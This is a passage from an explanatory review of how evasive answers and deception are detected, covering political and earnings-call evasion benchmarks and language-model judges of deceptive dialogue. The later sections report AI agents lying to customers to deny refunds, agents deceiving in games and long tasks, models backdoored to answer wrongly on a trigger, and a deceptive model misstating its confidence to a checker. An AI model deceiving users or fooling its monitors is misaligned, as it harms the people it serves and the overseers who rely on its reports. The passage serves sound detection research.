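An exchange from the competition data shows how to apply the scheme. The interviewer asked, "Would you campaign against Senator Joe Lieberman on Iraq?" The reply was "I'm going to stay out of Connecticut", the state that Lieberman represented. Sage and Greco gave their language models an ordered list of checks, which would classify the reply roughly as follows:

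1. The speaker doesn't ask for clarification, claim ignorance or refuse to answer, so this is not a clear non-reply.
2. He doesn't say yes or no, so it is not explicit.
3. The test for an implicit reply is whether a reasonable listener could restate the answer in one sentence without guessing. Here the listener could say, "He won't campaign against Lieberman." The type is therefore implicit and the level ambivalent.
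4. If the reply had failed that test, the remaining choices would have been partial, general, deflection and dodging.

Two of the three human annotators nevertheless labeled the answer "dodging", and the third labeled it "implicit". *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* reports that its language model also chose "implicit", which counted as an error because the majority label was "dodging". "Implicit" seems to fit the definitions better, since the speaker did not ignore the question.

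The organisers split compound questions, which reduces the number of partial answers. If an interviewer asks two things and a president answers one, the data contain one explicit reply and one evasive reply instead of a single partial one. Only 79 of the 3,448 training answers are partial. The classifier in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* found none of them. When its developers gave rare types more weight in training, it found 10% but did worse overall.

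The scheme doesn't record whether a refusal was justified. A president's refusal to discuss a hostage rescue in progress gets the same "Declining" label as a refusal to discuss a scandal. But the labels do separate open refusals from dodges, whereas EvasionBench puts both in its "fully evasive" category.

### Where people disagree

Annotators almost never confuse a clear reply with a clear non-reply, with a kappa of 0.97 in Thomas and colleagues' study. Kappa falls to 0.65 for clear versus ambivalent replies and to 0.43 for general versus implicit ones. Over the whole scheme, it is 0.64 for the three levels and 0.48 for the nine types.

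General and implicit replies are hard to tell apart because people differ in how much they read into vague remarks. In one exchange, an interviewer asked whether fiscal pressures might compromise US plans for a region. The speaker talked about the budget, the time he was spending in Asia and the value of the alliance. Annotators labelled the reply general, but the model in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* inferred that he was not concerned and labelled it implicit. The paper attributes such mistakes to step-by-step reasoning, which can produce a definite answer from what people regard as platitudes.

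Automated detectors have trouble telling clear replies from ambivalent ones. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* reports that its classifier made 55 errors on the 237 answers in the competition's hidden test set. In 36 of those errors, it confused clear and ambivalent replies. The classifier didn't label any of the 35 clear non-replies as clear replies.

### The SemEval-2026 results

The team TeleAI came first of 41 entries on the three clarity levels, with a macro-F1 of 0.89, and first of 33 on the nine evasion types, with 0.68. One passage in the organisers' overview gives the top clarity score as 0.85, but on the leaderboard that is the score of the second- and third-placed teams.

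The clarity scores are higher partly because each type belongs to only one clarity level. A system that mistakes a deflection for a dodge still gets the level right, since both are ambivalent. The strongest teams used this structure. TeleAI, for example, predicted the type first, with extra checks on uncertain cases, and then looked up its level.

The organisers revised their baseline scores after first publishing them. The March 2026 version of the overview gives 0.68 for both tasks, which would mean no team beat the baseline on evasion types. According to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, the final version gives 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for evasion types. By these figures, six teams beat the baseline on clarity and seven on evasion types. TeleAI beat it by 0.07 on clarity and 0.11 on evasion types.

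Performance is very uneven across the nine types. The table shows results for the best configuration in *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, which prompted Grok-4-Fast, a 2025 model from xAI, with one worked example of each type. Its macro-F1, an average over the nine types, was 0.51 on the 308 answers in the public test set.

| Type | Answers in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
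| Clarification | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claims ignorance | 8 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Explicit | 91 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Declining | 12 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| General | 52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Deflection | 21 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Implicit | 60 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Dodging | 54 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Partial | 6 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The model did well on reply types with recognisable wording, such as "I don't know", and badly on all five ambivalent types. It identified only 10 of the 54 dodges and wrongly labelled two other replies as dodging. It also labelled 42% of the implicit replies as explicit, which matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the speaker gave an answer.

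Macro-F1 gives every type equal weight, so the four requests for clarification contribute more than a fifth of the total score. Such small numbers also make the total imprecise. The 95% interval for the model's macro-F1 is 0.44 to 0.57, so differences of a few hundredths between teams are weak evidence that one system is better.

Prompted models did better in most configurations when they reasoned at length before responding. With a plain list of types and no examples, reasoning raised Grok-4-Fast's macro-F1 from 0.41 to 0.51. Fine-tuned classifiers such as RoBERTa generally did worse than the best prompted models, even when their developers adapted them to long answers. About 29% of the question-answer pairs are too long for RoBERTa to process in one pass. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* describes a classifier that reads overlapping sections and keeps the highest value of each feature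 across them. In cross-validation, its macro-F1 on the nine types was 0.45, compared with 0.42 when reading only the first section.

The hidden set used for the ranking seems to have been easier than the public one. Macro-F1 on the three levels rose from 0.66 on the public set to 0.76 on the hidden one for the Duluth classifier, and from 0.63 to 0.74 for Sage and Greco's best prompted model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the hidden set, 49% of the answers are ambivalent, compared with 67% in the public one, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because the Duluth classifier also recognised a larger share of both the ambivalent and the clear answers.

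### Counting any annotator's label as correct

Each test answer has three labels for its type, one from each annotator. A prediction is correct if it matches any of the three, according to the competition's web page, SemEval's *CLARITY*. Under this rule, both "dodging" and "implicit" would be correct for the reply about Connecticut.

The rule is defensible because the annotators often disagreed. All three chose the same type for only 125 of the 308 public test answers. They split two to one on 150 and chose three different types for the other 33. Picking a single correct label for those 33 would be arbitrary, and a detector that agreed with a reasonable minority view would lose points.

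*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* reports the same classifier's accuracy under different rules:

| Answers | Label that counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 125 with a unanimous label | The shared label | 58.4% |
| 150 with a two-to-one split | The majority label | 32.0% |
| All 275 with a majority | The majority label | 44.0% |
| All 308 | Any annotator's label | 59.1% |

These percentages correspond to 121 matches with a majority label and 182 with any label. At most 33 of the 61 additional matches can come from answers with no majority, so the classifier must have matched the minority label on at least 28 of the answers that split two to one.

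The rule also makes disputed answers look no harder than unanimous ones. Subtracting the 73 matches on unanimous answers from the total leaves 109 matches on the 183 disputed ones, or 59.6%, compared with 58.4% on unanimous answers. The rule counts two or three labels as correct for a disputed answer, so a guess is more likely to match. Picking one of the nine types at random would be right 11% of the time if each answer had one correct label, but 19% of the time under this rule.

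TeleAI's system, which won with a score of 0.68 on evasion types, may therefore agree less well with a single annotator or with a majority vote. Sage and Greco instead calculated a separate macro-F1 against each annotator's labels, and their best fine-tuned model averaged 0.37 on the public set. The scoring rule doesn't affect the clarity scores in the same way, because each answer has only one clarity label.

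### EvasionBench and earnings calls

Ma and colleagues piloted a five-level evasiveness scale, but annotators agreed at a kappa below 0.5. They merged the levels into three, which raised kappa to about 0.83. As with persuasion techniques, agreement rose partly because annotators no longer had to make the difficult distinctions.

On the final scale, a direct answer fully addresses the core of the question. An intermediate answer gives related information but sidesteps the specific request, and a fully evasive answer refuses, ignores the question or goes off-topic. In one example of an intermediate answer, an analyst asked how a company was thinking about its balance sheet and opportunities such as joint ventures and acquisitions. The executive replied that the company had a strong balance sheet and continued to evaluate opportunities.

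Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, separately labelled the answers in the 84,000 training examples. When they disagreed, those two models and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was more accurate. Two of the three judges were therefore judging their own labels, and if each had voted for its own, GPT-5.2 would have decided every disputed case.

The judges favored different labels on the 3,645 disputed answers. Claude labeled 53% of them "direct", GPT-5.2 labeled 57% "intermediate", and Gemini used "fully evasive" more often than the others. A detector trained on one model's labels would probably learn that model's threshold for calling an answer evasive.

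One person labelled the test set of 1,000 answers. A second person labelled 100 of them and agreed with the first on 89, for a kappa of 0.835 (rough 95% interval 0.74 to 0.93). Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate level. The kappa measures agreement between two people, so it doesn't show how accurate the model-made training labels are.

Ma and colleagues used the training examples to fine-tune Eva-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised its macro-F1 from 34.3% to 84.9%. The table compares the fine-tuned model with four larger models.

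| Model | Role in making the training labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B | None, but trained on them | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Labeller and judge | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Labeller and judge | 84.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | None | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge only | 80.9% |

The top three are Eva-4B, which is a small model, and the two models that labelled its training data. With 1,000 test answers, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the differences among the three are too small to rank them. Eva-4B's result is still useful because a small model is much cheaper to run on thousands of calls.

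Claude and Gemini may have had an unfair advantage, depending on how the human annotator worked. Ma and colleagues say the test examples have "expert human labels" but also call them "human-validated". If the annotator started from a model's suggested label, the test would favour the models that made the suggestions. Any advantage was probably small, because GLM-4.7 had no part in the labelling and still came within two points of the top score.

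A better comparison is with the second human annotator, whose labels had a macro-F1 of 89.0% against the first annotator's on the 100 answers they both labeled. Eva-4B scores about four points lower, which suggests there is little room for improvement on this test.

### How often speakers avoid questions

Peter Bull's 2003 analysis of five studies, cited by SemEval, found that politicians gave clear replies to 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70–89% for non-politicians.

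In the CLARITY training data, 30.5% of replies are clear, a lower share than in Bull's analysis. But the scheme counts implied answers as ambivalent, so some ambivalent replies may have given listeners the information they wanted.

Such rates also depend heavily on who labels the answers. Sage and Greco report that, of the same 308 test answers by presidents, one annotator labelled 106 (34%) as explicit, another 80 (26%) and the third 53 (17%). A detector trained mainly on the third annotator's labels would make the same presidents look much more evasive than one trained on the first's.

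Ma and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ian Gow and co-authors, which found that executives gave non-answers to about 11% of analysts' questions. That is close to the 10.3% of presidential replies that are clear non-replies, and it would be higher if the study had also counted vague and partial answers. The figure therefore doesn't show that executives are much more forthcoming than politicians.

Fully evasive answers make up a third of the EvasionBench test set, so Eva-4B's precision would be lower on real calls if only 11% of answers there are fully evasive. The model has an F1 of 92.4% on fully evasive answers. If its precision and recall are both 92.4%, it wrongly flags about 25 of the 667 other answers in the test set, or 3.8%. At the same error rates, if 110 of 1,000 answers on real calls were fully evasive, the model would catch about 102 of them and wrongly flag about 34 other answers.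 Its precision would then be 75%, so one flag in four would be a false alarm.

### Hedged answers and confident evasions

Eva-4B's most common error on EvasionBench is labelling a direct answer as intermediate, which accounts for 52% of its 152 errors, or about 79 answers. About 333 of the test answers are direct, so the model marks nearly a quarter of them as at least partly evasive.

Ma and colleagues examined these errors and found that the executives had typically given a clear answer in cautious language. In one case, an analyst asked whether something was still expected to occur, and the executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon." The human label was "direct", but the model labelled the answer "intermediate".

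The labelling scheme may have encouraged this mistake, since it lists hedging phrases such as "I think" and "it's possible" as signs of an intermediate answer. But executives have good reason to hedge about the future. "I think margins will fall by two points" answers the question, and dropping "I think" would only express more certainty than anyone has. A detector that penalises such phrases would favour executives who sound sure of themselves.

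*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* also names hedging as a reason its classifier marks clear political replies as ambivalent, but the evidence is weaker because none of the three real exchanges it gives for this error contains a hedge. In one, an interviewer asked whether an apology ruled out the question of honour, and the reply was "Yes. The United States is not going to apologize." Short or unusually phrased answers may be as much of a problem for that classifier as cautious ones.

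Confident wording can cause the opposite error. In 2006, an interviewer asked whether there was a specific target for reducing violence, and the reply was "Enough for the Government to succeed." The Duluth classifier labelled this a clear reply, although it contains no target. Similarly, when an analyst asks "how much" and the executive lists specific actions without giving a number, Eva-4B tends to label the answer direct, while the human label is intermediate.

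Better training might not remove all of these errors. Only 10.5% of Eva-4B's mistakes were unique to it, and five or six of the top models made the same mistake on about a third of the answers Eva-4B got wrong. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that those answers are ambiguous. The models could also share a bias, such as labeling every hedge as evasion. More human labels for the disputed answers would help distinguish these explanations.

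### From politics to finance

No published study appears to have trained a detector on earnings calls and tested it unchanged on political interviews, or the reverse. Ma and colleagues suggest that their method could work on political interviews and legal depositions, but leave testing this to future work.

Sage and Greco fine-tuned RoBERTa on a different collection of earnings-call answers, then continued training on the presidential interviews. The additional data consistently lowered macro-F1 on the interviews. They did not investigate whether the drop came from the difference between the two domains or from unsuitable training settings.

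Mismatched labels are another possible cause. The earnings-call answers were also labelled direct, intermediate or fully evasive, and Sage and Greco treated "fully evasive" as equivalent to CLARITY's "clear non-reply". In EvasionBench, "fully evasive" includes changing the subject without saying so, which CLARITY calls dodging and counts as ambivalent. If the labels Sage and Greco used follow the same definition, the model learned to group dodges with refusals in the first round of training and to separate them in the second. Dodges make up about a fifth of the presidential training data.

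Results from prompted models are indirect evidence that one detector can work on both executives' and politicians' answers. Without fine-tuning on either dataset, GPT-5.2 had a macro-F1 of 0.809 on EvasionBench, which covers executives, and 0.74 on the three clarity levels in the hidden SemEval set, which covers politicians. The lower SemEval score doesn't show that politicians' evasions are harder to detect, because each team wrote its own instructions for the model and the two schemes define their levels differently.

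## Language models as judges of deceptive dialogue

GPT-5.2 and the other prompted models in the evasion tests worked from written instructions, with no training on labelled answers. Researchers also use language models this way to judge whether a dialogue is deceptive. These judge models are easy to set up, but two of them can give opposite verdicts on the same conversation, even with the same instructions.

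### What a judge reads and returns

A judge model receives written criteria, a transcript and, in some systems, reference facts. It returns a label and usually a short reason. In the car sale, any false statement about the car's history might count as deceptive under the criteria, and the reference facts might include the garage's invoice. The judge should then flag the claim that the car has never needed a repair and cite the invoice.

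The judge in ASSERT, Microsoft's auditing system, uses ten criteria to apply a definition of deception that does not require intent. Six describe misconduct, such as inventing a source or giving in to a user's pressure over several turns. The other four describe good conduct that some situations call for, such as admitting uncertainty. The judge first determines which criteria apply. For example, it sets aside the criterion about accurately reporting actions if the audited model never mentions its own actions. It then marks each remaining criterion as met or broken and gives a reason. A conversation is compliant only if it meets every criterion that applies.

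Under this rule, a longer list of criteria produces more flags, because small error rates add up over criteria just as they do over turns. If errors are independent, as in the simple model that Fogliato and colleagues use, a judge that wrongly marks each of ten criteria as broken 2% of the time will flag 18% of conversations that break none of them. Splitting one criterion into two could therefore make a model look more deceptive even though its behaviour has not changed.

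A judge's stated reason may not match the transcript, so some researchers check it automatically. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which AI customer-service agents have a business incentive to deny people something they are owed, such as a refund. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, compares the conversation with a record of what the customer is owed and quotes the agent's false claim. A separate program counts the lie only if it finds the quotation among the agent's lines. This keeps made-up quotations from being counted as lies, although the judge could still misread a real sentence. The judge never sees the agent's private instructions, so it can't infer a lie from the incentive.

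Some deception is visible only over a long exchange. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent work through 14 linked consulting tasks for an AI supervisor. After the last task, a judge model reviewed each step with the full history available and recorded whether deception had occurred, its severity and the evidence for it. A market estimate in the twelfth task, for example, might look reasonable on its own but contradict the figure in the third.

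### Three judges and the same 120 conversations

Fogliato and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They audited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120 scenarios. Grok 4.3, an xAI model, wrote the scenarios and played the user for up to six turns. There were five scenarios for each combination of the six kinds of misconduct and four situations, such as a user who starts from a false premise or who relies on the answer.

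GPT-5.5 rated 82% of its own conversations as compliant. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 80% of them as compliant, and Grok 4.3 rated 95%. Chance variation can't explain that 15-point range. When GPT-5.5 judged the same conversations five more times, the rate stayed between 81% and 83%. For new conversations generated from the same scenarios, the rate was between 82% and 87%.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came within two points of each other, yet they disagreed on 26 conversations. Of the 36 that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only 10. Together with the compliance rates, these counts give the full table:

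| | Opus 4.7 flagged | Opus 4.7 passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 flagged | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 passed | 14 | 84 | 98 |
| Total | 24 | 96 | 120 |

Fogliato and colleagues do not report kappa, but it can be calculated from the table. The judges agreed on 94 of the 120 conversations, or 78.3%. Two judges who flagged 22 and 24 conversations at random would agree 69% of the time (22/120 × 24/120 + 98/120 × 96/120). Kappa is therefore (0.783 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) = 0.30.

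Kappa is low partly because the judges flagged few conversations. If each had flagged half of them, the same 78.3% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.57. But the judges also often flagged different conversations. Opus 4.7 flagged 10 of the 22 conversations that GPT-5.5 had flagged. If it had flagged the same number of conversations at random, it would have included four or five of those 22.

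The judges disagreed mainly about which problems were serious enough to flag. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions to a user who kept pressing, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. When both flagged a conversation, they mostly agreed on which criteria it violated.

Simplifying the task did not remove the disagreement. Fogliato and colleagues also asked the judges for a single verdict on each conversation, using the same definition of deception but without the ten criteria. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each rated 84% of the conversations compliant but disagreed on 20 conversations, which implies a kappa of about 0.37. They had disagreed on 15 of these before.

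### Rankings that change with the judge

Companies use compliance rates to compare models, so the team also audited Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 with the same scenarios. The table shows the share of each model's 120 conversations that each judge rated compliant.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
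| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranked as the most honest of the three models when it was the judge and the least honest when Grok 4.3 was. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 18 points in its own judgments and trailed by 17 in Opus 4.7's. Grok 4.3's ranking means little because it flagged only 11 of the 360 conversations, compared with 125 for GPT-5.5 and 68 for Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself least deceptive, while Grok 4.3 did not. The two self-rankings could reflect favouritism, but a model may also avoid whatever it would flag as deceptive, and so do well by its own standard even if it applies that standard equally to every model's conversations. The judges disagreed most about Opus 4.7's conversations, of which GPT-5.5 flagged 43 and Opus 4.7 flagged four.

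The judge also affects which weakness an audit finds. All three models did worst on false statements when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but worst on giving in to pressure over several turns when Grok 4.3 was. A developer who used one of these audits to decide what to fix might be responding more to the judge's tendencies than to the model's.

Fogliato and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable judges and treating a difference between models as decisive only if it is larger than the shift from changing the judge. This is sensible, but the judges could all make the same mistake.

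### How much evidence to require

Even with a single judge, the result depends on how much evidence the instructions require. Fogliato and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same conversations under the same definitions, changing only the standard of evidence for misconduct. When told to flag any plausible evidence and resolve doubtful cases against the audited model, the judge rated about 80% of conversations compliant. When told to flag only direct, unambiguous evidence and give the model the benefit of the doubt, it rated more than 90% compliant.

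The lenient standard of evidence lowered the original 82% by only about two percentage points, while the strict standard raised it by at least eight. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to flag on fairly weak evidence unless told not to.

The simulated user matters about as much. When GPT-5.5 replaced Grok 4.3 as the user, compliance again rose above 90%. The compliance rate alone isn't enough to determine whether the audited model behaved better with that user or had fewer chances to misbehave.

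### Agreement with people and with other judges

Other studies report much higher agreement than the 0.30 in ASSERT. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), GPT-4o and a human annotator separately labelled 50 chatbot responses as truthful or deceptive. They agreed on 86% of the responses (kappa 0.72). In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and a Qwen model marked 23 kinds of deceptive act in 48 game logs. Kappa was 0.79 between people and 0.71 between people and the model.

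*Confidently Deceptive* used GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to label deception and checked its labels against the majority view of human annotators. Its precision on deceptive responses was 94% and its recall 89%. These figures exclude responses that people found unclear, which are probably the hardest. Three other models then received the same instructions and the same 600 responses, half of which GPT-5 Nano had flagged.

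| Pair of judges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | 90% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 Nano and Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 0.39 |

These judges had an easier task than those in ASSERT because they were also given the speaking model's reasoning and a reference answer. The even split between flagged and unflagged responses also raises kappa. But judging by the agreement figures, Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged only about 150 of the 600 responses, half as many as GPT-5 Nano. A study that used Gemini 3.8 Flash for its labels would have reported far less deception by the same models.

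### The same label every time

A judge model can be consistent without being correct. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of judge models in general, measures consistency and correctness separately. It compares two judges' ratings of 300 responses with those of nine people. The people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97, so a judge that differed from them was probably wrong. People agree much less about deception, which makes it harder to check whether a consistent judge is correct.

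In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks. One or more are impostors, who try to kill crewmates without being caught. Players discuss their suspicions at meetings and vote on whom to eject. Gemini then sorted what the players said into kinds of deception.

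| Label | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal wording that misleads but is technically true | 91.2% |
| Falsification | A statement the speaker knows to be false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaving out relevant facts | 0.7% |
| Missing or uninterpretable | Text too incomplete to classify | 6.0% |

Gemini labelled every remark three times and gave 87.2% of them the same label each time, with a kappa of 0.83. This shows that its labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong. A program that labelled every remark as equivocation would be perfectly consistent and would match most of Gemini's labels.

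The check on correctness was much smaller, covering only 50 remarks. Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, and the two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. Neither figure is corrected for chance, which matters when one label is so common. Gemini and ChatGPT agreed on only 64% of the remarks. If Gemini labelled nine-tenths of this sample as equivocation, as it did in the full data, ChatGPT can have given that label to at most about three-quarters.

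Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents deceived mainly by equivocating and seldom told outright lies. This conclusion depends on counting equivocation as deception. Their example is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." An impostor might say this to avoid suspicion, but a crewmate who had been near Storage and seen nothing might say it too. If only falsification and concealment counted, about 97% of what they classed as deception would be excluded, and outright lies would make up three-quarters of the rest.

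The listed categories also include none for honest speech. If Gemini's instructions had no such option either, it would most naturally have labeled an honest but vague remark as equivocation. Equivocation was the most common label for both roles, even though crewmates had no killings to hide. Some crewmates may have been misleading the others, but it seems more likely that they were being honest in vague language.

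Equivocation was also more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. Games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more remarks to label.

Gemini was much less repeatable on another task, sorting 34,882 remarks by function, such as suggesting an action or stating a fact. It gave the same label in all three runs for only 40.9% of remarks. Even so, the overall result classed 98% of remarks as suggestions or requests. If every run had found 98%, the three would have agreed on at least 94% of remarks, so at least one run must have found a very different percentage.

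### Finding the mafia

Detectors can also be asked to identify deceptive speakers instead of deceptive statements. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo transcripts of Mafia, a game in which two players secretly belong to the mafia and the others try to vote them out, and asked it to name both mafia members. In 35 games, all the players were copies of GPT-4o. Another 28 games, played by people recruited online, came from an earlier study. The labels were the players' roles, and the paper defined everything a mafia member said as a lie.

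Averaged over the days of play, the detector correctly named at least one mafia member for 52.3% of the AI transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, compared with 37.8% and 40.3% for guessing. The detector named both members correctly for 8.1% of the AI transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do.

The evidence for that is weak. The two averages come from 111 and 87 transcripts, and many of those are longer versions of the same games. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the 6.3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

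The AI transcripts are also much longer. An average AI game had 269 messages of 110 words, or about 29,500 words, while an average human game had 73 messages of six words, or about 430. GPT-4 Turbo may have done worse on the AI games because it had to find its evidence in almost 70 times as much text.

Kao and colleagues reject this explanation because the detector became more accurate as they gave it more days of play. But extra days also reveal who the mafia has killed, one player each night, and the detector's explanations show that it had this information. Anyone killed at night is innocent, so the list of suspects shrinks. The last column of the table shows how often a random guess would succeed in a ten-player game if the guesser ruled out these victims.

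| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games | Guessing without the night victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% | 46.4% | 37.8% |
| Day 2 | 51.4% | 57.1% | 41.7% |
| Day 3 | 68.8% | 73.9% | 46.4% |
| Day 4 | 78.0% | 62.5% | 52.4% |

The detector improved by more than elimination alone would explain, so the later discussions and votes probably helped too. The length of the AI transcripts may still have hurt its accuracy. On the first day, before any killings, it did worse than guessing on the AI games. Cutting the AI transcripts to the length of the human ones would test this more directly. By the fourth day, only nine AI games and eight human ones were left, too few to compare.

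The AI players may also have been hard to tell apart because they were all the same model and wrote alike. That would help the mafia blend in even if its members were not skilled liars.

### Counting hedges and question marks

In *RogueAI*, visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two GPT-4.1 agents and decided which one to shut down. One agent was instructed to tell the truth, and the other was allowed, but not required, to lie. Players could ask each agent up to four questions. They chose the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%).

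The researchers then trained a logistic regression on four features of the agents' answers: the number of words, hedges such as "perhaps", question marks and ellipses. It correctly identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of the sessions held back from training. Question marks were the strongest sign, followed by hedges. The deceptive agent hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful one. Choosing the agent that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time, also better than the players did.

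The label here was the agent's assigned role, so the regression didn't have to detect lies and may have learned to recognise the effects of the agent's instructions. In all three scenarios, the deceptive agent's prompt told it to divert the conversation if the detective asked about certain matters, such as how it had sent an offensive email. Answering a question with another question is an obvious way to do that. A deceptive agent with different instructions might give direct, confident answers, and the same regression could then identify the truthful agent as the deceptive one.

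The task was also harder for the players than for the regression. The regression was trained on hundreds of labeled sessions, all based on the same three scenarios, while most players were presumably seeing the game for the first time. The players seem to have concentrated on content. They accused an agent directly in 37% of sessions, and their accuracy was 50.6% in those sessions and 60.2% in the rest. Asking about specific facts in the case did not help either.

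Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, 75.6% accuracy on pairs of agents corresponds to about 69% on single agents. The study didn't test a judge model on these sessions, so it doesn't show whether a language model reading the whole exchange would have been more accurate than four simple counts.

### Asking the speaker how sure it is

*Confidently Deceptive* tests another method that needs little compute, which is to ask the speaking model how likely its own answer is to be true. After answering, the model picks one of ten categories, from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct". Each category covers a tenth of the scale from 0 to 1, and the midpoint of the chosen category becomes the model's stated belief, *b*. The detector's score is 1 − *b*, so an answer that the model rates as unlikely to be true gets a high score. The deception labels came from GPT-5 Nano,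 which was not given the stated belief.

The paper's summary reports "detection scores" of up to 0.99 for deception that the researchers had requested and up to 0.89 for deception that arose without a request. These scores are AUROCs, not accuracies. In the detailed results, the highest figure for unrequested deception is slightly lower, at 0.884.

| Speaking model | DeceptionBench, no request to lie | MASK, no request to lie | ThoughtCrime, all instructions pooled |
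|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.951 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.716 | 0.825 | 0.978 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.600 | 0.677 | 0.992 |

The last column is much less informative than it looks. ThoughtCrime is a set of ethical dilemmas, which the researchers ran under five different instructions. GPT-5 Nano flagged at most 1% of responses under the two instructions that did not ask for a false answer, and between 64% and 100% under the three that did. A detector could score very well just by detecting whether the model had been told to answer falsely, and a model with that instruction has an obvious reason to call its answer incorrect.

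The first two columns are a fairer test because they compare deceptive and non-deceptive responses given under the same instructions. The results are good for Qwen, mixed for GLM and poor for GPT-OSS, although each GPT-OSS figure is based on fewer than 30 deceptive responses with a stated belief. Asking how firmly the model could defend its answer worked less well, with AUROCs of 0.732 and 0.723 for Qwen.

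Stated belief was also hard to raise through prompting. When the researchers asked for a false answer delivered with maximum certainty, Qwen's stated willingness to defend its ThoughtCrime answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85, but its stated belief in them stayed below 0.1. The researchers also showed Qwen and GLM their own answers in a new conversation without the original instructions. The models still gave the unrequested deceptive answers less credence (0.16 to 0.56 on average) than their other answers (0.77 to 0.81).

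The method still requires a model that deceives in its answer to be candid about it in the next line. None of the instructions told the models to hide their doubts when answering this question. A model trying to deceive whoever was checking it could say that its answer was almost certainly correct.

Training can also remove the signal. The researchers tested models that others had trained to give wrong answers whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared. GPT-5 Nano flagged only 11% to 25% of these answers as deceptive, because nothing in the reasoning suggested an attempt to mislead, so the researchers used factual correctness as the label. In five of six cases, the models still tended to rate their wrong answers as less likely to be true, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.85. In the sixth, a version of Qwen gave wrong answers when it saw a woman's first name and rated them almost as likely to be true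 as its correct ones (0.87 against 0.89), for an AUROC of 0.53. If that model believed its wrong answers, they were not lies and a lie detector should not flag them, but missing them would be a failure for a detector meant to protect users from false information.

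## Confidence thresholds and base rates

A deception score of 0.81, like the one in the car sale, usually doesn't mean there is an 81% chance that the seller is lying. How often a flag is right depends on how the detector produces its scores, the threshold for flagging, and how common lies are in the material.

### Where the number comes from

Detectors produce scores in three main ways. A trained classifier calculates a score from the features of the text, and training pushes that score towards the share of lies among similar examples. A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word (a *token*) that it could write next, so a program can score the text by comparing the probabilities of "Deceptive" and "Truthful". The third way is to ask a judge model how confident it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100.

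A detector is *calibrated* if about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are lies. Afrin and Shihab (2026) stress in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a detector calibrated on one kind of material may not be calibrated on another.

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on training data in which half of the statements are lies. A score of 0.8 then means the odds are 4 to 1 that a statement is a lie. In conversations where only 5% of statements are lies, close to the rate in the Diplomacy games, truths are 19 times as common as lies. Even if liars and truth-tellers word their statements exactly as before, a statement that still scores 0.8 now has odds of 4 to 19, or a 17% chance, of being a lie.

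The statements also keep their order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A detector can therefore rank statements well while its scores are badly wrong as probabilities.

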